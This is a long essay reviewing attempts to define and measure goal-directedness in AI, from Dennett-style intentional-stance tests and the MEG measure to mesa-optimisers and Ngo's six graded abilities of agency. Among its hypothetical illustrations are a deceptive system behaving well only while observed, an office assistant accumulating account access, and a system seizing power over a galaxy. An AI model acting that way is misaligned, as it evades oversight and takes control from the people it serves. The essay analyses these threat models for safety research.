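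A program can predict the twitching robot's behaviour by printing "twitch" again and again. A program that treats the robot as a maximiser has to model the world, calculate the results of every possible movement and look up which result scores highest before it also prints "twitch". The second program is much longer and no more accurate. Fernandez compared the maximiser theory of the robot to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and did it.

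The choice of programming language changes the length of a program by at most a constant, because adding an interpreter of fixed length lets any program written in one language run in another. This constant hardly matters when the record of behaviour is long, but it could determine the result when the record is short.

The noughts-and-crosses players are an awkward case for the proposal. The shortest program that reproduces the table player's moves is probably minimax itself, which takes a few dozen lines, while the table may need thousands of entries. The table player therefore has a goal, judged by its games. It still has one after the rule changes, since it plays like a minimax player that follows the old rule. This makes some sense, because somebody used minimax to fill the table. A commenter on Shah's essay had suggested that making or even specifying such a table involves goal-directed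 behaviour. Shah agreed that some goal picks out the behaviour, but added that this goal need not be inside the AI system or long-term.

Shah's main answer to Fernandez was that the proposal proves too much if it is meant as an argument for AI risk. Many of Shah's relatives treat their laptops as if they were pursuing some goal, and this may be the best model they have, but it gives them no reason to worry that their laptops will take over the world. The objection works against the version of the proposal that depends on the observer. It is weaker against the version based on the shortest program, which is the same for every observer. The drawback of that version is that no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given behaviour.

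A reply to Shah pointed out that a definition of agency should cover mice, which are agents but not dangerous. On this view, a system's danger depends on how powerful an optimiser it is according to one's best model of it. Another commenter doubted that the definition would help with the questions that matter most. To learn whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, one has to predict its behaviour and compare it with that of various maximisers. Anyone able to do that could work out directly whether the AI would deceive people.

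### Agents and devices

A year and a half before Fernandez, Orseau and colleagues had built a working version of the comparison. They consider a system that receives observations x and produces actions y, one at each step. A device is any rule that maps what has happened so far directly to an action. An agent is a goal together with a procedure that chooses actions which serve it. An observer starts out with equal confidence in both and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

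P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)]

Here M_g is the probability that agents would produce these actions, averaged over the candidate goals, and M_d is the corresponding average for devices. Both kinds of system can make mistakes. An agent takes a wrong step with probability ε, and the calculation averages over many values of ε.

The experimenters tried this by steering a triangle through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the candidate goals. A device's move could depend only on its last move and on what was in the next square (a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons). That gives 6 × 4 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so about 10¹⁴ possible devices. The table below scores each family's predictions of the triangle's path as −ln P, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

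| Path | Devices | Agents | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| to the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| towards one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, with probability 0.92 |

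For the magenta balloon, the exact difference is 6.85, so the probability of an agent is 1/(1 + e^−6.85), or about 0.999. The clumsy walk to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's, because the balloon is so hard to reach that a device would be unlikely to get there. For the path that changes direction, the result depends on allowing agents to switch goals occasionally, because an agent with one fixed goal scores 92.1, worse than the devices. Neither family explains the random moves. Both do slightly worse than guessing among four moves 100 times, which scores 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6.

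These results agree with intuition, but the experimenters supplied the four goals, meeting Ngo's objection by building the prior knowledge into the test. If "stay away from walls" had been on the list, the wall-follower might have come closer to counting as an agent. The result also depends on how one weighs devices against agents. Orseau and colleagues note that nearly everything may look like an agent under one otherwise attractive weighting, because it penalises devices for the computing time they need but does not penalise agents for their planning. They suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate. They call their definition relative for such reasons.

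Xu and Rivera note that the test ran only in small gridworlds, and they attempted experiments in more complex settings. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether one can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent and no one has to adopt any of them.

### Five properties and a disagreement about structure

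Shimi, Campolo and Collman took another approach in their literature review of January 2021. They extracted five properties that any definition should account for:

- a restricted space of goals, because if every utility function counts as a goal, every system has one;
- explainability: the more goal-directed a system is, the more a description by goals should improve on a mechanical one;
- generalisation: a more goal-directed system adapts better to changes around it;
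- far-sightedness: it takes account of consequences further in the future;
- efficiency: it makes faster progress towards its goal.

Generalisation has the widest support. For over fifty years psychologists have distinguished goal-directed behaviour, which is deliberate, effortful and flexible, from habit, which is automatic, inflexible and takes little effort. The table player acts only from habit. Far-sightedness comes almost entirely from AI safety, where the worrying scenarios involve long-term plans. Neither Dennett nor the neuroscientists require it. On competence, the review distinguished efficiency from the ability to reach a goal at all, and a system needs only a minimum of that ability. A beginner at chess wants to win as much as a master does, but has worse beliefs about how to do it.

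The reviewers thought two proposals especially promising. One was the intentional stance with expected utility as its model of an agent, as in Fernandez's comment. The other was a formal definition by Vanessa Kosoy. Roughly, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some utility function and some prior beliefs, any policy that does at least as well needs a program at least g bits longer than the description of that function and those beliefs. The twitching robot scores close to zero because its program is so short. Shah's construction doesn't raise a policy's score, because its utility function is about as long as the policy it copies.

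Shah and another reader questioned the review's method. They would rather look for a definition under which the argument for AI risk works, and conclude that the argument is wrong if there isn't one. A reply defending the review was that it would be hard to prove that no such definition exists. If the argument failed under a good formal version of what researchers already mean, that would be strong evidence against it. Both projects seem worthwhile, but a definition chosen to make the argument work still has to describe systems that people might build.

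Shimi stated his view in the title of a June 2020 post, *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural*. A behavioural definition, such as Dennett's, depends only on what a system does. A structural definition depends on how it works inside, for example on whether it searches through options and ranks them. The players of noughts and crosses show why people disagree, because they differ only in structure in ordinary games but also in behaviour under the reversed rule.

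Ngo preferred to start from how training produces goals, and gave three reasons in a comment on the review. First, there were no AGIs to observe yet, so any prediction had to start from how people would train them. Second, a deceptive system might behave well while it was being observed. Third, if engineers built a dangerously goal-directed system, they would need to know where its goals came from in order to change the training. The reply was that a behavioural definition can also cover behaviour nobody has observed yet. Researchers could use tools for examining the inside of a network to check whether a system met the definition, but they would first need to know what to look for.

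The behavioural and structural views of goal-directedness disagree less than their names suggest. Two systems that would behave identically in every possible situation are equally dangerous, so behaviour is what ultimately matters. But nobody can observe a system in every situation, and its structure is some of the best evidence of how it would behave in the others. For example, anyone who reads the code of the two players can tell immediately which one will cope with a new rule.

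### Putting a number on it

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. Given a utility function, they consider decision makers at every level of skill, from random to perfect, each making as few further assumptions about behaviour as possible. They then find the one that best predicts the system and ask how much better it does than pure guessing. With a single decision the measure is

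MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d)] − ln(1/n)

where π_β(d) is the probability that a decision maker of skill β gives to the system's actual choice d, n is the number of options, and E is the average over the system's choices.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives it an 80 per cent chance of doing so, and has an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing between the two directions with equal probability gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure records how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot influence, and doubling every utility does not change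 the score.

They also tried the measure in a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge. Scores fell as they mixed more random moves into a good policy. When they enlarged the target area, a perfect policy scored lower for reaching it, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when the algorithm could choose the utility function, the score stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares and a narrower goal fitted it better.

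MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge limits to their measure. If goals can concern the system's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the highest score, as in Shah's construction. They avoid this by letting goals concern only other variables, such as positions on the grid. The result then depends on which variables the experimenter picks, and the system's goal may involve one that was left out. The measure also describes behaviour only in the situations the system encounters, so it misses what the noughts-and-crosses example illustrated. They suggest that looking inside a network might eventually do better on this point.

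Success at a task partly reflects ability, which such a measure does not separate from the will to succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove it. Shah was one of the co-authors. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate

GD = (E[R_actual] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random])

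where E[R] is the expected result: what the model achieves, what random choices would achieve, and what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, full use of a model's abilities would give 18, and its actual towers average 17. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or two thirds. A weak model that does its best scores 1.

To estimate the "full" result, the researchers split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. The tasks used three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so repeated measurements gave a more accurate estimate. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block and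 recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, applying the same errors to the block heights and always picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks the model divided the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it also had to build them, with a 20 per cent chance that a random action would replace its own and a 20 per cent chance that a passage from Wikipedia would interrupt it.

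They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task and part. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Most often, the models measured too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when finding its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers it was told to build but no better than the others when it also had to plan them, so its goal-directedness score was lower. Telling the model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

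The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers let a tower collapse and checked whether the model rebuilt it. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They may be right, but all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's responses. The study also covers only goals given in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may stop measuring for that reason, so a low score for tower-building doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks goals.

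### Whether an objective measure is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In their technical cases, random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour because there is no cheese in the grid or because a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. These cases are only limited objections, since the measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives zero when the mouse cannot affect the outcome, and Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the comparison with abilities in the 2025 study might resolve the remaining cases.

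Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might not want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. One can always add another condition, and each version is a different goal that may fit everything observed so far. Shah left the same gap open. Observing the mouse in new situations, such as when the cheese is swapped for another food, can rule out some of these goals, but no finite set of trials can rule out every alternative.

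The formal models also assume one agent in a world that does not react to it. When two mice are after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. The calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

They argue that looking inside the system would not help, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and part of a goal may lie in the environment. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese while representing only something yellow. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, which shows that raw weights can be hard to interpret. But the result is weak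 evidence about goals, because the networks only classified points and took no actions that could serve a goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions clearly, and recommend watching AI agents in realistic simulations. Their case against objectivity is convincing if "objective" means independent of any choice of variables and candidate goals. But once an observer has made those choices, the system's behaviour can still prove the resulting predictions wrong, which is enough to make Shah's test informative.

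Newer work also gives some reason to think that goals may leave a readable trace inside a network. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from systems that store and stabilise information about them. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) intervened on a 64-layer language model that writes code. They gave it lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether a list of words contains a palindrome, and looked for a representation of the next task among its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text.

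Researchers found a signal in the combined output of 122 heads in a language model that represents what the model is about to do. Three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model began a job, they could get a correct plain-English description of it from the signal more than 90 per cent of the time. When they copied the signal from a Python program into a half-written C++ program, the model usually carried out the same job there, with a mean success rate of about 87 per cent. The C++ code uses different words and symbols, so the signal represents what to do but not how to do it. Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones, so the percentages are somewhat inflated.

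This is structural evidence of something like a goal, and it allows successful predictions in a new setting. But the goals came from the prompt, and the model apparently does not maintain them on its own. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model keeps rereading its instructions and comparing them with what it has written so far. They could make it switch to a different task halfway through by changing what the heads took from the instructions. They also found that models of this size do not reliably keep pursuing a goal when someone puts an obstacle in the way.

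## Six graded abilities in place of a single goal

Reading a neural network is much harder than reading the code of a noughts-and-crosses program, but with a structural definition researchers would at least know what to look for. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues proposed one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Ngo tried to improve on this definition.

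The minimax player is an optimiser in this sense and the table player is not, even though they make the same moves. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but doesn't search for anything, although the person who designed it did.

Training is also a search, because gradient descent looks for weights that give a low loss. That makes gradient descent an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimiser. The network it produces may run a search of its own. If it does, they call the network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is their opposite of "meta") and the objective of its search the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent hidden inside it.

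The mesa-objective is whatever objective gave good results in training, rather than one the engineers chose. Several objectives may do equally well in training, as with the warehouse robot and its red bin.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the objective a system appears to pursue when observed from outside. They concede that even a brick arguably has one, like the one Shah constructed for the twitching robot, but consider it neither interesting nor useful to know. A mesa-objective avoids this problem because the system has to use it in its own calculations.

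They offered a toy model of when training favours a mesa-optimiser. Suppose a system faces N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend a total effort of P bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies still under consideration. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself, in whatever situation it meets, costs f(x) of that effort. Training divides the rest among the N situations, so the total effort that goes into each one is

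(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P = 100 and, for illustration, f(x) = x². With one situation, the best x is 0.5, and the total rises only from 100 to 100.25. With ten situations, the best x is 5, and the total rises from 10 to 12.5. With twenty, it is best to spend the whole budget on a network that does 10 bits of searching, which doubles the total from 5 to 10.

The model gives a reason to expect more searching where tasks are more varied. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, whereas the best chess programs of the time used search that engineers had built in. But the model doesn't show that gradient descent will find a network that searches. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before the algorithm helps at all.

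### Two objections to the definition

Ngo wanted a definition that describes how a system thinks. He argued that neither utility functions nor Dennett's intentional stance accounts for a system that tries to achieve something but doesn't take the best actions for it. (The 2024 measure by MacDermott and colleagues does allow for mistakes.) He called the definition of an optimiser a promising start but raised two objections.

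One objection was that nobody knows what "explicitly represented" means for a brain. Hubinger and colleagues use people as their main example of mesa-optimisers and refer to the objective function "stored in the human brain". Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people have other objectives and sometimes decide not to have children. This is a good example of a gap between two objectives, but it doesn't show that the brain contains anything like a written objective. Ngo asked what, if anything, a brain represents explicitly. Another critic concluded that people presumably don't qualify as mesa-optimisers.

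The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported the research, and the glossary on its page for the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* requires only that the objective be "internally-represented". This is easier to satisfy but still doesn't specify what counts as a representation. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one. In 2021 Hubinger told Filan that optimisation was "notoriously difficult to define" and described the paper's definition as very mechanistic.

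Ngo's other objection was that the definition puts gradient descent in the same class as a human planner. Gradient descent only computes which small change to the weights would lower the loss. It can't accept a worse position now to reach a better one later, and it has no model of a world in which it is acting. A human planner has both abilities, and uses them when, for example, taking out a loan to study medicine. An account of dangerous agents has to distinguish gradient descent from such a planner, because the older argument concerns systems that make long plans and foresee interference.

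Search may also be the wrong thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for this. The critic who doubted that people qualify pointed to a small network that does no explicit search but heads for the nearest key after training in a simple game with chests and keys. A system can thus pick up an unintended aim without being a mesa-optimiser.

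### The list

Ngo replaced the single test with six abilities. Each is a matter of degree, and in a 2022 interview with Ngo, Filan compared them to sliders:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that what it does affects the world;
- planning: it considers a wide variety of possible sequences of actions, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it decides which of these plans is best by the value of their outcomes;
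- scale: effects that are far away or far in the future can make a difference to its choice;
- coherence: the whole system works to carry out the one plan it judges best;
- flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change and doesn't simply repeat a pattern of behaviour.

Ngo thought the list was a good starting point, though he did not claim it was precise or complete. He also thought it was the right kind of analysis, because it shows that a system can fall short of full agency in many ways. If each of the six abilities had four levels, there would be 4⁶ = 4,096 possible profiles, and the AI in the older argument would have only one of them.

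### Self-awareness and planning

Self-awareness here is a kind of knowledge and doesn't require consciousness. A warehouse robot has some self-awareness if it includes its own arm in its map of the building and can predict that a shelf will fall if the arm pushes the shelf.

Ngo's example of a low score is an AGI trained on abstract, third-person data. It might develop a very sophisticated model of the world that leaves out itself and its outputs. He suggested that an advanced physics model or language model could be like this. A physics model running on computers inside a building, for instance, might forecast the building's temperature without counting the heat from those computers. Its forecast would be slightly too low even if its physics were excellent.

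A reader who wrote a long critical reply to Ngo's report thought that many systems would learn about themselves anyway. A robot's body is in every scene it encounters and nearly always affects what happens next, so a good model of the scene will include the body. The same applies to a system that learns by experiment, since it has to deal with the results of its own actions. This seems right, and it makes the physics model a better example than the language model. A new language model can learn a good deal about systems like itself from large collections of text, which contain descriptions of language models and samples of their output.

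Planning depends on how many kinds of action a system considers and how far ahead it looks. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are 10⁶ plans, or a million. A system that only ever considers two of the ten actions has 2⁶, or 64. Ngo expected highly intelligent agents to be able to make long and sophisticated plans, but he noted that, like people, they might not always use this ability. Engineers might also train a system to consider only restricted plans. For example, a question-answering system might only ever consider working through a problem one part at a time.

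The critical reader agreed but worried that a system with restricted plans could fall far behind one without restrictions, because a general planning ability is probably useful in so many tasks. Another commenter doubted that restrictions remove goal-directedness and thought they mainly make it harder for a system to carry out a deceptive plan. Ngo answered that a restriction is one factor in making a system less goal-directed but doesn't guarantee that it lacks goals. He said that people often plan only among things they have seen others do, and that this makes them less goal-directed.

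### Consequentialism and flexibility

In moral philosophy, consequentialism is the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong. Ngo applied the word more broadly, to any agent whose preferences between actions depend mainly on the actions' consequences. He thought it natural to expect this of agents whose reward in training depends on the state of the world.

People are far from fully consequentialist, because they often follow rules. A witness may refuse to lie in court even when she is sure that lying would lead to a better result. People also rule out some kinds of reasoning they don't endorse. A commenter thought Ngo had understated this. People also act from habit or instinct, imitate others, and do things simply because they enjoy them.

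The critical reader replied that rules can be part of good consequentialist reasoning. Working out every result is slow and error-prone, so an agent may learn that following a rule gets better results in some areas. That is true of some rules, but an agent may also follow a rule for its own sake. A case in which the agent knows that the rule will give a worse result can show which it is doing. The witness would lie in such a case if she had told the truth only because honesty usually leads to better results. If she still tells the truth, her score for consequentialism should be lower.

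Shah's construction doesn't undermine Ngo's definition, because the definition concerns how the system itself decides. An observer can write down a function that treats twitching as the outcome the twitching robot values, but the robot still scores zero because it doesn't compare any outcomes.

Flexibility resembles Shah's test of predicting behaviour in new situations. Ngo called behaviour that lacks it "sphexish", after a digger wasp, *Sphex*. In an often-repeated story, the wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she inspects the inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres in the meantime, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she will do this dozens of times.

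According to Ngo, an inflexible agent could develop where one initial plan is usually enough, or where planning takes time away from acting. The critical reader thought an AGI would think so much faster than a person that it could reconsider its plans more often. This addresses the concern about lost time, but a system that never had to replan in training would still lack practice at it. Ngo also imagined a group of AIs that plan together, where a single member can carry out a plan but isn't very good at rethinking it when something goes wrong.

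### Scoring some familiar systems

In his report, Ngo briefly applied the abilities to several kinds of system. Table entries marked N follow his remarks. The unmarked entries apply his definitions to cases he left open or described vaguely, and readers could reasonably score some of them differently.

| System | Self-awareness | Planning | Consequentialism | Scale | Coherence | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
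| Calculator | none (N) | none (N) | none (N) | none (N) | none (N) | none (N) |
| GPS navigator | none | slight | slight (N) | slight | slight | slight |
| Question-answering system | none | slight (N) | none (N) | none | slight | slight |
| Most animals | varies (N) | slight | varies (N) | slight | varies (N) | partial |
| Human | high | partial (N) | partial (N) | partial | partial (N) | high |
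| AGI of the older argument | high (N) | high (N) | high (N) | high (N) | high (N) | high (N) |

Ngo counted the navigator as consequentialist to a limited extent because it routes drivers differently depending on the traffic. He thought it might also have some of the other abilities, but only slightly. It most clearly lacks self-awareness. If it sends thousands of drivers down the same side street, they will cause a traffic jam that it failed to predict. A navigator that accounted for the effects of its own advice would have a little self-awareness.

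The definitions also leave open the range of situations in which a system should show these abilities. Within a road network, the navigator compares a very large number of routes and recalculates as soon as the driver misses a turn, which looks like excellent planning and flexibility. It scores low only because it can't consider anything except routes. Anyone who uses the list therefore has to choose the range first, and narrow systems will score much higher if that range covers only their own task.

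The question-answering row describes one possible design, which splits each question into parts by a fixed procedure and never compares the effects of giving different answers. Ngo held that a question-answering system could lack either planning or consequentialism. The critical reader was less sure, because a user might ask how to run a company for the next ten years, and a good answer would require the system to plan on someone else's behalf. This is a fair point about what such a system has to know, but Ngo's definition of planning concerns the system's own behaviour. A system could work out a ten-year plan for a company without considering any action of its own beyond the next answer.

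A low score for one component also doesn't mean that the larger system would score low. The critical reader imagined a mediocre stock-trading program that asks a superintelligent question-answering system how to make the most profit. The trading program supplies the goal and the actions, the other system supplies the intelligence, and together they might be a very capable agent.

People get partial scores because of ordinary failings. They can plan but often don't, they keep rules, and they have conflicting desires. Their score for scale is an average, since some people work for results they won't live to see and others rarely think beyond the coming week.

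### An optimiser in disguise

A commenter on Ngo's report argued that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together amount to "an optimizer in disguise". A system with all three considers how its plans would affect a world that includes itself, then picks the plan with the best outcome. Ngo had listed these abilities separately, but the system still needs a standard for judging which outcome is better. That standard is an objective, which again raises the question of where in the system the objective is.

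Ngo conceded that much more work was needed to make this clear. He said he had objected mainly to the idea of an explicitly represented objective function, and that his own definition relied more on the system representing the value of its choices. He didn't know how much of an improvement that was.

Some systems can represent how good their choices are without containing a formula that defines what makes an outcome good. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. The system then takes the action with the highest Q. If Q is 7 for turning left and 4 for turning right, it turns left. The network can make these estimates without a formula for what makes an outcome good. People are often in a similar position. A buyer may know which of two flats she prefers without being able to state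 the standard she is applying.

The commenter was not fully satisfied. An explicit objective is an obviously strange thing to look for in a brain or a network, which gives people a reason to clarify or replace the idea. Ngo's list includes essentially the same idea less conspicuously, so readers may not notice that the problem remains. The commenter allowed that Ngo's approach might still turn out better in the long run if it helps someone find a more natural way to define the objective. This assessment seems fair. The list improves on the earlier definition by distinguishing gradient descent, which has no self-awareness and doesn't plan, from a human planner. But it doesn't explain what makes one outcome matter more to a system than another.

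A different complaint points to the same gap. One reader found the list hollow because it has no emotional component, although the only known agents are living things that feel pain, pleasure and attachment. Agency may not require feelings, and Ngo's definitions don't. But in animals, feelings help provide what the list leaves out, a preference for some outcomes over others, such as food over hunger and company over isolation. A system could have all six abilities to a high degree and still be indifferent between all outcomes, and so have no reason to choose one plan over another.

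### Whether the abilities come together

Some of the abilities depend on others by definition. A system without plans can't adapt its plans or be unified in carrying one out. A system that gives no weight to outcomes usually won't be sensitive to distant ones unless one of its rules refers to them. Another commenter asked whether a system needs self-awareness and planning to be consequentialist. Q-learning is some evidence that it doesn't need much of either, because the network's estimates account for future rewards even though the system only compares single actions and may have no model of itself.

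These dependencies still allow a system to be strong in some abilities and very weak in others. A chess program can search many moves ahead and adapt to every reply without any notion that it is a program. It is harder to say whether advanced AI systems will have such uneven profiles, and this question was close to the centre of a disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky.

In the interview with Filan, Ngo said that he and Yudkowsky agreed more than their published debate might suggest. An AI that carries out an instruction has to work out intermediate steps and achieve them. Its users want it to be good at this, but they don't want it to manipulate people along the way. They also want it to find general patterns everywhere except in its own goals, so that a small task doesn't grow into a large one. Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's view that such exceptions become more unnatural as a system becomes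 more intelligent, and very hard to maintain at the upper limit.

He doubted that the same holds for systems that are only somewhat, or even significantly, better than people at intellectual work. He argued that evolution specialised people in activities such as expanding into new areas, gathering resources and fighting, rather than in mathematics or economics. AI systems might therefore overtake people at useful research before they overtake them at seeking power, even if they eventually do better at both.

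Filan objected that useful research may already require the dangerous combination. An AI that does safety research has to reason well about means and ends, and it has to think about people to know what counts as making an AI safe. Ngo agreed that this is a reason not to just tell a system to solve the problem and wait for an answer. He thought closer supervision or a better understanding of these systems might be enough, though he couldn't name a proposal he was confident would work. His hope is plausible, but it depends on uneven profiles lasting long enough for people to use them.

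### How to weigh the scores

Ngo gave no formula for combining the scores. When a commenter questioned whether an agent must keep one goal forever, he answered that we should class something as a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of the criteria, even if it isn't perfect on all of them. People are the standard example of goal-directed agents, but in the table above they score high on only two of the six criteria. His rule therefore makes sense only if "highly" means high compared with ordinary machines and animals.

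Adding up the scores would be misleading for some purposes. If none, slight, partial and high count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the human row totals 14 out of 18. A system that scores high on everything except scale, where it scores zero, totals 15. It would count as more agentic than a person, yet it would have no reason to gather resources for next year, because next year's outcomes don't affect its choices.

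In the older argument, an AI seeks power as a means to something else. To do so, it has to consider plans that involve gaining power, foresee that it will be the one holding the power, and prefer those plans because of their later results. The weakest of these abilities therefore matters more than the total, and high scores elsewhere don't make up for a missing one. Inflexibility would be less of an obstacle, since a rigid plan for gaining power might still succeed if nobody interfered.

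Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 argument for AI risk uses a shorter list. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk* summarises it as starting from the premises that transformative AI will be agentic and strategically aware, with four more premises leading to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Strategic awareness is roughly an understanding of what gaining and keeping power would make possible. It goes beyond Ngo's self-awareness, because a system could know that its actions affect the world without understanding power. The shorter list suits an argument that needs to state only what a dangerous system must have, but Ngo's is more useful for describing systems that have only some of these abilities.

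### Agency and power-seeking

A highly agentic system need not seek power, because its behavior also depends on what its goals are. Ngo's example is an AI whose goal is to remain subordinate to people. It could have all six abilities to a high degree and still never try to gain influence over anyone.

The critical reader did not expect this by default. An AI that wants to be subordinate might try to create a world where its subordination is perfect and certain. It could then find many reasons to gain influence, as long as nobody regarded its actions as insubordinate. The objection resembles Bostrom's point about the agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and never stops checking that it has them.

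The objection is stronger if the AI treats subordination as an outcome to secure in the future, because it may then have reason to gain influence now. If the AI instead treats subordination as a rule about how to act now, gaining influence without permission would break the rule. But an agent that keeps a rule when breaking it would lead to better results scores lower on consequentialism, so the safest version of Ngo's example may be slightly less than maximally agentic. Ngo claimed only that such an AI "might never" seek influence, and the objection doesn't refute that.

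Conversely, a system with modest abilities might seek power if power is its final goal. Ngo noted that some people want power for its own sake, and that an AI might too. Evolution gave people short-term drives, including one towards power, so it is hard to tell how much of their pursuit of influence comes from reasoning about distant goals. An AI with a similar drive wouldn't need long plans. Suppose training has made an office assistant tend to acquire access to more accounts whenever it can. It could accumulate a lot of access one account at a time, without considering what the access could be used for. But its low scores would make it easier to notice and stop, because it would plan poorly and be unable to adapt.

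It is not always clear whether two systems differ in their goals or in their agency. One commenter compared two systems that both try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. System A thinks about the proof. System B seizes power and turns the galaxy into a supercomputer before working on the proof. Ngo had described this kind of difference as a difference in goals, where one system aims to solve the problem by thinking about it and the other aims to solve it by any means possible. The commenter thought that the two systems could have the same goal and that B just had more agency, because it considers more varied plans on a larger scale.

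Both descriptions fit what the two systems have done so far. They differ on what System A would do if someone told it that it could get far more computing power by taking over other people's machines. If A had merely never thought of this, it may now do it. If its goal is to solve the problem by thinking with the resources it has, the suggestion will make no difference.

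## How far a trained system's goal reaches

System B takes over a galaxy before it starts on its proof, so it must be able to consider very distant results when it chooses what to do. Ngo called this ability "scale". A commenter on his report pointed out that the term covers a wide range of systems, from those that prefer a distant result over a near one on a single occasion to those that consider almost nothing but distant results.

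Scale carries most of the weight in the older argument because power usually costs something now and pays off later. Suppose a warehouse robot delivers ten parcels an hour. It could spend an hour taking control of a second, slower machine, which would then deliver two extra parcels an hour. Over H hours, the takeover changes the number of parcels delivered by

2(H − 1) − 10

If the robot's choices depend only on results over the next four hours, the takeover loses four parcels, so the robot carries on delivering. If they depend on results over the next forty hours, the takeover gains 68 parcels. The robot has the same goal and intelligence in both cases.

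Ngo therefore limited the instrumental convergence thesis to agents whose final goals are large enough to benefit from things like resources and survival, and which pursue those means even when this leads to extreme outcomes. How large the goals must be depends on how soon the benefits of power exceed the losses from acquiring it. If the robot could take over the second machine in one minute, it would make up the lost deliveries in another five, so a ten-minute horizon would be long enough.

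A group can also gain power even if none of its members thinks on a large scale. Ngo observed that humans took over the world without anyone planning centuries ahead. It was enough for many individuals to extend their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further.

### Goals built from concepts

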